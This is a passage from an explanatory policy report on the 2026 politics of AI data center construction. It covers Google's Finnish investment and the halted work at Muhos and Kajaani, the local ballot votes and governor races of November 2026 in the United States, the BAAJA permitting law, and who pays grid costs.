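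The disagreement is largely about what would happen without the foreign project. Building a campus in Abu Dhabi adds risk for the United States with little benefit if the same campus would otherwise be built in Texas. If Abu Dhabi would otherwise fill a campus with Chinese chips, the United States would lose a customer and some influence by staying out, though the weights of American models would not be there to steal. Sacks's argument therefore depends on whether China could supply enough good chips to fill a large order.

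Brookings wants the government to decide which AI work can go to which countries and under what conditions, but it doesn't argue for a ban. On that basis, Finland looks much safer than the Gulf because it belongs to NATO and the European Union, and Google would run the sites itself. However, Finland has a long border with Russia, and European law would still apply to the data.

### Google's announcement of 9 September

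Google has been in Finland since 2009, when it bought a former paper mill in Hamina, on the south coast. The data center there opened in 2011 and uses seawater for cooling. On 9 September 2026, Google (2026) announced that it would invest at least €13 billion, about $15.1 billion, in Finland in 2027 and 2028. The money is for Hamina and for new sites in Kajaani, Muhos and Vaala, farther north. Google called this its largest single investment in Europe.

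Two of the new sites were already in environmental review. The Muhos plan was for nine data center buildings on about 571 hectares, according to Ymparisto.fi, the Finnish environmental administration's website. The Kajaani plan was for eight buildings on 405 hectares, according to Luonnonvarakeskus, Finland's natural resources institute, in its comment on the review, *Kajaani-Otanmäki Palvelinkeskus -hankkeen YVA-arviointiohjelma* (2025).

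Google hasn't disclosed how much power the sites will use (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google will invest €13bn in four Finnish data centre sites*), but the size of the investment allows a rough guess. Based on CSIS's estimates of American construction and chip costs, $15.1 billion would buy about 1,500 MW of buildings without chips, or less than 700 MW with chips included. Some of the money will go to other infrastructure, which would lower both figures.

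The power supply has several parts:

- **Nuclear.** Google signed a 22-year contract with the Finnish utility Fortum to buy power from the Loviisa nuclear plant. The contract covers up to half of the plant's output, according to Hong (2026), in *Meet the data center capital of Europe*. Loviisa supplies about 10% of Finland's electricity, so Google could be buying up to 5% of the national supply.
- **Wind.** New contracts with two wind developers bring the capacity that Google supports in Finland to 629 MW. This total includes older contracts, and wind farms produce well below their full capacity on average.
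- **Storage.** A 94 MW battery near the Kajaani site should start operating in late 2027.

The nuclear contract does more to keep an old plant open than to add new supply. Google says that Loviisa couldn't have kept running past 2030 without Fortum's investment program, which would extend its life to 2050 and raise its output somewhat. According to *Our blueprint for responsible clean energy growth in Finland* (Frances and Vens, 2026), a post by two Google energy managers, Fortum had yet to make investment decisions on about €700 million of the €1 billion program.

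Frances and Vens also cite a Google-commissioned study of a hypothetical 1 GW of new demand. It found that putting the demand in the Oulu–Kajaani region rather than in southern Finland would save Finnish consumers €520 million over 20 years, or €26 million a year. This doesn't show whether Finnish households' bills would be lower with the data centers than without them.

Google expects the construction to support more than 37,000 jobs across Finland, and the finished sites to support 7,000 a year, including jobs at suppliers and local shops as well as at the data centers. For comparison, the Hamina campus employed about 400 people full-time in 2024, according to Metsähallitus (2024), the state enterprise that manages Finland's public forests. Google also promised €31 million over four years, about 0.2% of the investment, for education and economic projects in the four municipalities.

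### Trump's objection and Finland's reply

On 14 September, five days after the announcement, Trump wrote on Truth Social that he was "not happy" with the plan. He said Google wanted to build a massive plant in Finland only because it found permitting too difficult in the United States, and that he wanted the company to change its mind, according to *Trump* (2026), a report in the northern Finnish newspaper Kaleva.

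The complaint was part of a longer post about AI. Trump predicted that AI and data centers would be the greatest engine of economic growth in history, and called warnings that AI could take over the world a hoax. The trade site ServerNews reported in *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026) that he ranked AI and data centers above oil, gold, diamonds and the internet, and promised that nobody would stop the industry while he was president. In the parts of the post that the two outlets reported, he threatened no tax or other penalty.

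He also made no security argument there. Finland is a safer host than the Gulf states on most of the risks that Brookings lists, yet Trump had promoted the Gulf projects and objected to the Finnish one. The difference makes more sense as a matter of investment, since the Emirates had promised to pay for data centers in the United States as well, while Trump saw Google's €13 billion as money that American permitting had driven away.

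Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, responded the next day in an interview with the news agency AFP. He said Google's investment would be good for relations between Finland and the United States, according to Kaleva's *Googlen Suomen-investoinnit ovat hyväksi Suomen ja USA:n suhteelle, sanoo Stubb AFP:lle* (2026). He described Trump as headstrong and their relationship as pragmatic, and credited him with getting NATO members to spend more on defense, which helps countries on the alliance's border such as Finland. In the reported remarks, Stubb did not address the claim about permits.

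### Whether American permitting sent Google to Finland

Google's vice president for global infrastructure cited growing demand for Search, Maps and Gemini as a reason for the plan in *Google deepens its commitment to Finland with a €13 billion investment* (Koley, 2026). Google added in its press release that the sites would serve people and businesses in Europe. It never gave American permitting as a reason in its announcements of the plan.

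Google said it chose the locations within Finland for their access to electricity. It worked with the national grid operator, Fingrid, and the government agency Business Finland to find places with existing power lines and carbon-free generation nearby. Fingrid's chief executive said the north produces more power than it uses and has significant room on the grid for new customers.

This is only moderate evidence against Trump's claim. Google had little reason to say that Finland was its second choice while announcing an investment next to a prime minister, or to complain publicly about American officials whose permits it needs. The timing of the project is better evidence.

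On 28 November 2024, the Finnish government allowed Metsähallitus to sell Google about 1,400 hectares in Muhos and Kajaani for more than €27 million so that Google could expand its data centers. Google was preparing to build in northern Finland before American resistance became a serious obstacle. Trump had not yet returned to office, developers had canceled few American projects over local opposition, and New York's moratorium was more than a year and a half away.

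But buying land doesn't commit a company to building on it. Google's subsidiary Tuike Finland had not made a final investment decision when the Muhos project entered environmental review, according to Ymparisto.fi. Google announced the full investment in September 2026, after cancellations in the United States had risen sharply. Opposition at home could have led Google to invest more or sooner, but only its internal plans would show whether that happened.

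Other companies have chosen Finland for reasons that faster American permits wouldn't change. Microsoft is building data centers in southern Finland to give Finnish customers local computing and storage. TikTok announced a €1 billion site in Kouvola in April as part of a program to keep European users' data in Europe, Hong reported. Google's plan has a broader purpose, and some of its computing could probably be done in the United States, since the extra distance barely matters for a chatbot.

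The evidence doesn't support Trump's claim that permitting was the only reason. It may have been one of several, but no direct evidence supports that. Google's plan, at about $7.5 billion a year, is also small compared with the industry's total spending. Brookings cites analysts who expect the largest cloud companies' capital spending to pass $1 trillion by 2027.

### The halt in Muhos and Kajaani

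Google may have gone to Finland for easier permits, but it soon ran into trouble there too. In September, Google wrote on its page for the Muhos site that it was doing only preliminary work and that all of it complied with its permits. But the Finnish public was already asking whether the tree felling was legal, according to Demokraatti's *Viranomainen pysäytti Googlen työmaat Muhoksella ja Kajaanissa* (2026).

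On 6 October, the Finnish Licensing and Supervision Authority, Lupa- ja valvontavirasto (2026), told Tuike Finland to stop preparatory work that significantly changed the environment at Muhos and Kajaani until the environmental impact assessments were complete. The company had to stop at once, and by 23 October at the latest. The authority objected that workers had already removed trees and topsoil, built roads and altered ditches, although an assessment is supposed to identify such effects before they happen. Hong (2026), in *Google told to halt work on Finnish data centers*, reports an estimate that the company had cleared 250,000 trees at Muhos.

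The notice allowed planning, measurements and soil surveys to continue, and it didn't cover Hamina or Vaala. The authority could take enforcement action if Google refused, but the company complied. On 12 October, Google said it had suspended the work, while reserving the right to stabilize the sites with the authority's permission (Koskela, 2026, *Google vastasi viranomaiselle*). Two days later, it said it would resume only after the assessments were finished (Rahko, 2026, *Google ilmoittaa jatkavansa töitä Muhoksella ja Kajaanissa vasta ympäristövaikutusten arvioinnin valmistuttua*).

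An assessment can easily take half a year, so the halt could last beyond the winter, according to *Googlen työmaiden keskeytys saattaa jatkua jopa talven yli* (Kallio, 2026). On that estimate, work at both sites would still be halted in December 2026 and could restart around April 2027, a few months into Google's two-year investment period. The halt would be shorter than the year or so Governor Hochul expects New York's study to take.

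Finns have raised some of the same objections as Americans. By late October, Hong reported, more than 96,000 people had signed a citizens' initiative for tighter control of data centers, above the 50,000 needed to bring an initiative before parliament. It asks lawmakers to protect the price and supply of electricity for other users and to charge data centers a fee that would compensate local communities for environmental damage.

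## The votes on data centers in November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centers. They favored limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). On the same day, candidates who had called for a pause in data center construction won the governor's races in Texas, Georgia and Maine.

The figure of 40 out of 41 covers only that day. Voters had decided six local measures earlier in the year, all in favor of limits, which brought the total to 46 out of 47. In December, Clarksville, Arkansas, was due to vote on two measures on bonds for data centers, and Mandan, North Dakota, was due to vote on a ban.

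### What the measures did

On some measures, voters decided whether to approve a limit. On others, they decided whether to approve something a data center needed, such as a zoning change, so a "no" vote counted as a vote for limits.

| What voters did | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Banned all data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Banned large data centers, or nearly all of them | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
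| Adopted a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Adopted zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Required voter approval for big projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Required financial guarantees | 1 | Ohio |
| Rejected a rezoning or a new permitted use | 5 | Ohio (4), Nevada |
| Rejected terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ohio |
| Opposed data centers in an advisory vote | 9 | Illinois (7), New Jersey, Ohio |
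| Rejected an extra review of industrial projects | 1 | North Dakota |

Nine of the 40 votes in favor of limits were advisory, so only 31 had legal force. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reported that every place but one had either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. That is an overstatement, because a town that requires a financial guarantee can still end up with a data center.

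*Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives election-night figures showing that more than 87% of voters in Perry, Ohio, backed the guarantee requirement and that Trenton, Ohio, passed its ban by 80% to 20%. Mahoney put the overall vote against data center development at 77%, higher than the 66% who backed the tax-break measure in Port Washington, Wisconsin, in April.

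Janesville, Wisconsin, now requires voter approval for any development on its former General Motors site that costs more than $450 million. At CSIS's estimate of $10 million per megawatt for the building alone, a data center would reach that threshold at about 45 MW. In Boulder City, Nevada, voters refused to add data centers to the approved uses for land in the Eldorado Valley. Edgewater, Florida, banned data centers in its city charter, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

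The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require extra review of certain industrial developments, including data centers. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) described the result as sparing developers another layer of red tape. It was a mild victory for the industry, because residents could vote "no" without wanting a data center if they thought the existing review was good enough.

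### Ohio's charter bans

Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes, in 18 communities, and more than 125 local moratoriums were already in force there. The most important votes were on city and village charters. A charter is a local government's equivalent of a constitution, and in Ohio only voters can amend it. A council can repeal an ordinary ordinance if a developer makes a good enough offer, but it can't repeal a charter ban on its own.

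In Ohio, residents can force a charter vote with few signatures. The state constitution requires signatures equal to 10% of the number of people who voted in the last regular municipal election. These elections take place in odd-numbered years, when turnout is often low. In Trenton, 1,277 of 8,197 registered voters voted in November 2025, so a petition needed 128 signatures.

Five residents of Trenton, Ohio, submitted a petition for a data center ban with 336 valid signatures in July 2026. The city council refused to put the ban on the ballot, arguing that the petition needed signatures from 10% of all registered voters, or 820. The Ohio Supreme Court ruled for the residents, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* (2026). A company building a data center in Trenton had joined the case to oppose them. The court said the city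 could hold a special election instead of putting the measure on the November ballot, but it went to voters on 3 November.

Most of the bans copied the 25 MW limit in Conserve Ohio's statewide amendment, which had missed the 2026 ballot. Reports differ on the number of local bans. The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio* counted nine communities that passed versions of the Conserve Ohio proposal, while The Blade's *Ohio voters reject large data centers in all 10 communities* (2026) counted ten with bans on the ballot. Bonatesta's total of eleven matches the places Trapnell and Rogelberg named between them: Conneaut, Defiance, Granville, Hubbard, Oregon, Pataskala, Piqua, Sunbury, Trenton, Upper Sandusky and Urbana.

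All of the bans passed. Ruddock (2026) wrote in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that ten communities had amended their charters "to support" large data centers, but this appears to be an editing mistake, since the local article Ruddock links to reports bans. It's less clear which bans cover all data centers and which cover only large ones. Trapnell listed five outright bans in Ohio, including Granville's, while Bonatesta counted three. The local article described Granville's as a ban on large-scale data centers, which supports Bonatesta's lower count.

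### Which projects the Ohio votes could stop

A ban may not stop a project already under way. Organizers in Trenton hope to keep out an 18-building Amazon Web Services data center, but Rogelberg reported that the ban probably won't affect a four-building Amazon campus under construction nearby. Sunbury's ban targeted another possible Amazon project, whose future was still unclear after the vote.

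Piqua, a city of about 20,000 people, went further than the others. Its voters banned data centers by two to one and recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, who had approved a Meta data center in November 2025. According to Mobley (2026), in *Piqua special recall election has its roots in a data center dispute*, they did this in a separate special election, and residents had to take an extra step to vote in it. Stanciuc described the project as a $1 billion data center of up to 1.4 GW. At CSIS's construction costs, $1 billion would cover only about 100 MW of buildings, so the 1.4 GW figure may include later phases. It is uncertain whether the ban can stop the already approved project.

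The fight in Upper Sandusky, which has fewer than 7,000 residents, began in June. Smartland Energy proposed a 150 MW natural gas plant that would sell its power directly to a data center on the next parcel. Smartland said it wouldn't build, own or run the data center. Angela Huffman, a farmer who leads the watchdog group Farm Action, told the Ohio Capital Journal that the group became concerned about data centers because of their effect on farmland.

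In Wilmington, city leaders had rezoned four rural residential parcels for a proposed $6 billion data center. Opponents needed 1,122 signatures to force a referendum and filed 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. About 80% of voters then rejected each rezoning. The votes block the project more directly than a general ban would, because the developer can't use the land as planned unless the city rezones it again.

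The result in Ashville was probably less drastic than it first appeared. Rogelberg reported that residents had voted to block a campus already under construction. Bonatesta reported that they had rejected a summary of terms meant to guide the village's negotiations with the developer EdgeConneX. Losing those terms could delay the project or leave the village with a worse deal, but it doesn't obviously stop construction.

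Other communities set conditions on future projects:

- **Grove City** now requires voter approval for developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The developer Headwaters wants to build at least six warehouses of servers there, according to Geniusz (2026), in *From Trenton to Grove City, data centers are on Ohio ballots*.
- **Perry** requires a developer that wants certain tax breaks to take out a bond, which works like insurance if the promised local tax revenue doesn't arrive.
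- **Monroe and Sprigg townships**, in Adams County, adopted zoning so that a data center can go only on land zoned for that kind of use. Adams County residents also helped start the statewide campaign, according to WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026).

The local victories could make the statewide campaign slightly harder. The number of signatures needed for a constitutional amendment depends on turnout in the last election for governor. *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (Kasler, 2026) reported that turnout in November set a record. Conserve Ohio will therefore need more than the 413,000 or so signatures it needed in 2026. It had 76,626 in June, according to *Data center ban fails to make fall ballot* (Tribune Chronicle, 2026). After the election, the group also asked state lawmakers to pass a 12-month moratorium before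 the end of the year.

By the end of November, the data center industry had replied that it would work to earn the trust of Ohio communities, according to *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (Pirani, 2026).

### What the new governors promised

New governors could affect far more construction than the local votes did. Stanciuc reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned US capacity. But restrictions can be much weaker than a ban, and none of the governors-elect takes office until January 2027, so their promises had no legal effect in early December.

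In Texas, Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after blaming him for the speed of data center construction. She promised a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. On 21 September, Abbott had told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits, so Hinojosa could start by keeping that halt in place.

Hinojosa may find it hard to change the regulator's course because Abbott appointed its commissioners, who serve staggered six-year terms. The promised laws must pass the legislature, where Democrats won the House but not the Senate. Its regular session ends in mid-2027, and the next one doesn't begin until 2029. If the chambers can't agree, Hinojosa would have to call a special session, lift the moratorium without the laws, or extend it for much longer than voters may have expected.

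It's also unclear how a moratorium would treat projects that companies have already started. Two Texas sites under construction have a combined capacity of more than 8 GW. The larger is Nexus Hubbard, a 6.4 GW campus meant mostly for the AI company Anthropic.

In Georgia, Democrat Keisha Lance Bottoms called for a statewide pause on data center construction. A governor can try to slow state environmental permits, as Kathy Hochul did in New York, but halting all construction would probably require a law. Republicans kept the Georgia Senate, and the House was still too close to call on 5 November.

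In Maine, Hannah Pingree, another Democrat, has the easiest path to a moratorium because the legislature already passed the one that Governor Janet Mills vetoed in April. Bonatesta found that Republicans had not gained seats in any state legislative chamber by 5 November, so Pingree will probably work with a legislature at least as favorable to a pause. Lawmakers would still have to pass a new bill, and they may again argue over an exemption for the former paper mill in Jay.

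Ohio may belong on this list too. In *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, Mansoor (2026) included the state's Democratic governor-elect among those who had promised moratoriums, though Ruddock did not. Republicans still control the Ohio legislature but lost their supermajority in the House, so the new governor may find it easier to veto a bill that overrides local bans than to get a statewide moratorium passed. The governor's races in Kansas and Alaska were still undecided on 5 November, but Ruddock wrote that both states looked likely to elect candidates who wanted to pause construction until statewide rules were in place.

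Some new US senators also campaigned against data centers, but they will have less control over them. James Talarico of Texas wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion, but only the state legislature can repeal it. As a senator, Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan can vote for the federal regulation he supported, but he can't impose the moratorium he backed in Ypsilanti Township.

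### Georgia's utility commission

In November 2026, Democrats also won a majority on Georgia's five-member Public Service Commission, which oversees the state's electricity rates. Republicans had controlled the commission for about thirty years when Democrats won two seats in special elections in 2025, after campaigns focused on data centers and electricity bills. Democrats kept those seats in 2026 and won a third.

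The commission has a lot of influence over what Georgia Power, the state's largest electric utility, may build and how much of the cost it may pass on to households, though it doesn't choose data center sites. The new majority could use large-load tariffs to shift more of the cost from households to data centers, which could protect household bills even if Bottoms never gets a moratorium. Developers would then have to decide whether their projects were still worth building at the higher price.

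### What AI groups got for their money

The main pro-AI spending came from a network linked to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Its major donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Ruddock reported that the network spent millions of dollars on races from South Carolina to Arizona, with little success.

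The group Build American AI spent at least $2.54 million on television in Ohio, according to an analysis by the news site DeSmog. Voters still chose limits on data centers in all 21 local measures. They also replaced Republican Senator Jon Husted with Democrat Sherrod Brown, who had called Husted "the face of data centers".

The advertising may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how the votes would have gone without it. But the margins in Trenton and Wilmington were so large that advertising would have had to change the minds of about three in eight opponents to produce a tie. The television spending was tiny next to the $40 billion that companies plan to invest in Ohio's AI infrastructure by 2030, so the industry could afford a much larger campaign next time.

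### Whether data centers decided the election

Some people took the results as a sign of national opposition to data centers. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the revolt against them one of the top issues of the election, and Mansoor called it the clearest takeaway from the election.

The best evidence for this view is an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cited, in which 56% of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But a voter can have several major concerns, so the figure doesn't show that data centers mattered more than prices or Trump. The question also combined data centers with AI in general, so someone worried about losing a job to AI could have answered "major" without thinking about data centers.

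The breadth of the Democratic gains suggests a broader cause than data centers. By 5 November, Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats and had increased their numbers in 33 states. They gained 308 seats in the 2018 midterms, during Trump's first term, when data centers were not a national campaign issue. Of the ten chambers that switched from Republican to Democratic control in 2026, only the two in Wisconsin were in a state with a data center measure on the November ballot. That comparison is imperfect because Texas, Arizona and Michigan also had big disputes over data centers.

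Ruddock, who was sympathetic to the opponents, also cautioned that one issue rarely decides statewide and national races. Voters worried about the cost of groceries and gas, corruption in the Trump administration, and violence by immigration agents. Political Wire, a news site that covered the local measures in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), argued that Trump had hurt Republican candidates for governor.

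Data centers and living costs are hard to separate, though. El-Sayed presented data centers as part of the affordability problem, and an organizer in northern Florida told Mahoney that residents kept bringing up data centers and utility bills together. In close races, data centers may have helped Democrats by giving voters a local example of why their bills were rising, but the exit poll can't show how many votes this changed.

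The ballot measures are stronger evidence of opposition, but the towns that voted weren't a random sample of American towns. A town that wanted a data center had little reason to hold a vote. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, Mahoney reported, so they took place where opponents were organized enough to collect signatures.

Even so, this probably doesn't explain most of the result. In the NBC poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community, almost the same as the 77% who voted against data centers in the local measures. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohio residents favored a temporary ban on new construction. Boulder City's measure came from the local government rather than a petition, and it lost as well. Towns without a ballot measure might still vote differently if a developer offered them enough tax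 revenue, because people answering a poll aren't turning down a particular sum of money.

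## Efforts in Washington and by companies to get data centers built at home

On 3 December 2026, a month after the local votes, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). Geman (2026), in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, called it Washington's most consequential energy overhaul in years. The law should help data centers get electricity sooner, and it makes them pay more for the grid. But it does little for a developer when a town won't rezone the land.

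### The permitting law

Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the bill in September. The Senate passed it 62–33 on 19 November and the House passed it 249–176 on 1 December, according to the National Association of Counties' *U.S. Congress passes comprehensive permitting reform bill with key county wins* (2026).

The bill divided Democrats much more than Republicans. Fifteen Democratic senators, including Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, voted for it, and only two Republican senators voted against it, according to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). CBS News reported in *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026) that 46 House Democrats supported it and 165 opposed it. House Democratic leaders objected that it weakened environmental review, tribal sovereignty and access to the courts. In *President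 Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026), the White House promised faster permits, lower costs and more jobs.

Much of the law concerns the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. The most thorough kind of study is an environmental impact statement. The White House Council of Economic Advisers found that recent ones averaged about 1,700 pages and took 4.2 years, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). The law includes these time limits:

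- one year for an environmental assessment, which is a shorter study
- two years for an environmental impact statement
- 90 days after the statement for agencies that took part in it to decide on any remaining permits, and 120 days for other agencies
- 150 days to file certain lawsuits over Clean Water Act approvals

Congress had already set the one-year and two-year deadlines in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023. NEPA applies only when a federal agency has a decision to make, so a data center on private farmland may never need an impact statement. In Saline Township, Michigan, for example, the main fights were over township and state decisions. The deadlines matter more for the power supply, because new nuclear reactors and interstate gas pipelines need federal approval.

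The law also gives the federal government more power to choose routes for certain large transmission lines, a decision usually left to states. Lines that cross several states are hard to build partly because each state wants the others to pay. Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, told DiGangi that the cost-sharing rules were probably the most important part of the bill (*BAAJA gives federal regulators ‘bigger hammer’ to break transmission blocks*, 2026).

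The research firm Rhodium Group modeled the version of BAAJA that senators introduced in September. Its report, *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026), projected that companies would build lines between regions almost three times as fast as in the past decade and add 17 to 249 GW of extra clean power by 2040. That range is too wide to give a good estimate of how much power data centers would gain.

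Faster approval of power lines could make it harder for opponents to stop data centers by fighting the lines that supply them. In Virginia, opponents of a $3 billion data center could still fight its substation and power lines after the county had approved the project. But the new federal authority covers large transmission projects, so it may not apply to a short line that serves a single campus.

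Most of these changes will take time. Federal agencies have 180 days, until about the start of June 2027, to change their rules. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has 18 months, until June 2028, to write a rule on planning power plants and transmission together. A developer that starts a data center now could finish it before the FERC deadline.

### Whether the law touches local zoning

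BAAJA doesn't appear to change local zoning. EconoTimes lists the bill's subjects as NEPA, clean water, endangered species, transmission, energy projects, nuclear licensing and historic preservation. Geman's summary doesn't include land-use rules either. The National Association of Counties credited the bill with "key county wins", which it probably wouldn't have done if the bill took zoning away from its members.

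The law is nearly 500 pages long, so it may still limit local governments in smaller ways. Environmental groups told ABC News that the law would make it harder for communities to challenge energy projects. A town that opposes a gas plant next to a data center might therefore lose some of its options in court but keep its vote on the data center.

### Making data centers pay for their power

The rules on who pays for the grid may reduce opposition more than the deadlines do, because residents often complain about electricity bills.

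The Trump administration started with a voluntary promise. In his 2026 State of the Union address, Trump said the White House had negotiated deals in which technology companies promised to pay for their own energy. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that "all of the brand-name hyperscalers" had agreed, according to E&E News' *Trump wants to move on data centers. Not so much Congress*. Trump's proclamation on this Ratepayer Protection Pledge called it a guarantee that data centers' energy needs wouldn't raise household electricity costs, as quoted in Must Read Alaska's *Begich Introduces Companion Bill to Meet Data Center Energy Demands*.

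The pledge gave little detail about what the companies would pay for, according to TechRadar's *Families, farmers and small businesses should not be forced*. A company could pay for all its own power and still break the guarantee by driving up wholesale prices, unless it added enough new supply to match its demand.

In June 2026, FERC told regional grid operators to fix their rules on data centers, but its orders stopped short of what the administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). One order went to PJM, whose territory includes Virginia. Consumer advocates from five states complained that the order didn't address who pays for upgrades to the wider network, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026).

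The House tried to turn the pledge into law. By mid-September it had passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, according to the National Association of Counties' *U.S. House passes the Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026). E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill* reported that Google and Microsoft backed the bill. It covers the power plants, transmission lines and local wires that a large user needs, according to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat’s answer to Trump’s ratepayer protection pledge*. But the bill only requires state utility commissions to consider making data centers pay, so a commission could presumably reject the idea.

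BAAJA is stricter, requiring utilities to charge data centers more for transmission and use the money to lower what other customers pay, according to *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026). The rule covers facilities used for AI, software services and cryptocurrency mining. Utilities must also report their electricity sales to data centers separately, according to *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026), which should help outsiders check who is paying for what.

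Goggin and colleagues at the power consultancy Grid Strategies estimate that data centers would pay $55 billion in transmission costs, about $35 billion more than under current policy. Edwards reports that the estimate covers ten years, so the extra cost is about $3.5 billion a year. That is tiny compared with the largest cloud companies' capital spending, so it is unlikely to stop them from building in the United States.

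It's less clear how much of the total cost the law covers. Edwards wrote that large data centers would have to pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. Goggin and colleagues counted only transmission costs and described further protections that states could adopt.

The difference affects customers' bills. The hypothetical utility's fixed charge rises from $50 to $56 per megawatt-hour because it spends $400 million a year on a power plant and lines for a new data center. If $100 million of that is for transmission, and the data center pays it on top of the ordinary charge, the utility spreads the remaining $1.3 billion in fixed costs over 25 million megawatt-hours, and the charge is $52. Other customers avoid most of the increase but still pay more than before, unless the state also makes the data center pay for the power plant.

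Estimates of the savings vary too. King and colleagues projected that the law would lower household electricity bills by $50 to $78 a year in 2040. The Council of Economic Advisers projected savings of $178 to $251 a year, more than three times as much. The lower estimate seems safer, because the White House was promoting the legislation when its advisers published theirs. Both estimates compare bills with what they would be without the law, so bills could still rise even if the law saves households money.

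Some lawmakers want to keep data centers off the grid entirely. The DATA Act would let companies run them on self-contained power systems, Must Read Alaska reported. This would protect neighbors from grid costs but could put a gas plant next to them.

### What Trump's executive orders can do

Trump signed two executive orders on data centers in 2025, according to *Federal Actions and Local Decisions Shape Data Center Expansion*. In April, he told cabinet officials to identify coal-powered sites that companies could reuse for AI data centers. In July, he ordered faster federal permitting for data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power.

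It's unclear how many projects either order has sped up. Old coal sites are attractive because they often have a large grid connection and land already used for industry. But reusing an industrial site doesn't guarantee local support, as the vote over the former General Motors plant in Janesville, Wisconsin, showed.

Neither order changed who decides on zoning. The developer of a 1,200 MW data center in Bessemer, Alabama, still needed the city council to rezone 670 acres from residential to light industrial use, even though the project was 12 times the size threshold in Trump's July order. The council voted to rezone the land in November 2025.

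An executive order directs federal agencies in how to use their existing powers, but it can't give them the power to overrule a zoning board. The main exception is federal land, where local zoning has much less force. The government can lease some of that land to developers, though they would still need water and a grid connection.

Oregon's two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, pushed for an amendment to BAAJA that would have banned data centers on public lands, but the Senate passed the bill without any amendments from rank-and-file members.

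### Who could overrule a town

Congress could probably use its power over interstate commerce to ban local moratoriums or to take over the approval of large data centers, as it did with interstate gas pipelines.

Congress could also copy its approach to cell towers. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, local governments still decide where towers go, but they can't effectively prohibit wireless service and must justify a refusal in writing. A similar law for data centers could let a county choose the site and set noise limits but not refuse every site.

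Congress can't order a town board to approve a rezoning, because the Supreme Court has ruled that the federal government can't force state and local officials to carry out federal programs. Congress would have to override the local rule itself or offer money to governments that cooperate.

In 2025, the House voted for a moratorium on state and local AI rules as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it. The Center for American Progress Action, a liberal advocacy group, argues that the moratorium would have stopped local governments from protecting residents against harmful data centers. This is debatable, because a ban on AI rules might not cover zoning rules on noise.

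Congress could also restrict construction. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he would consider pushing for a data center moratorium if lawmakers couldn't pass federal safeguards, according to E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*.

State legislatures have the clearest power over towns. County officials in West Virginia and Texas have limited power to regulate data centers, but residents still hold them responsible, according to the National Association of Counties' *County leaders push for a voice in data center regulation authority* (2026). In states whose constitutions protect home rule, such as Ohio, courts may have to decide how much the legislature can limit local authority.

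For now, states seem more interested in regulating data centers than in forcing towns to accept them. States enacted 97 data center bills between 2024 and 2026, according to the National Association of Counties' *Data center legislation surges as states shift from incentives to oversight* (2026).

### Whether anyone should

The main argument for overruling towns is that the benefits of AI are national while most of the burdens are local. Even if each town has good reasons to refuse, the country can end up with too few data centers. People who think the United States is in a close race with China worry more about this, because they see delay as dangerous in itself.

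Senator Martin Heinrich, one of BAAJA's sponsors, opposes moratoriums for a different reason. He thinks they send projects to places with lower standards, and probably to "the communities with the least ability to push back". This is a problem with letting each community decide alone, but it's a better argument for national standards than for overruling towns, because poor communities would be no better protected if Congress merely banned moratoriums.

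The best argument for local control is that residents live with the noise and the lost farmland, and know more about both than Congress does. The power to refuse a project also gives them leverage. Related Digital would have had less reason to pay for fire services in Saline Township if the township had had no say over its project. Trump's advice that communities should make developers pay them depends on their power to refuse.

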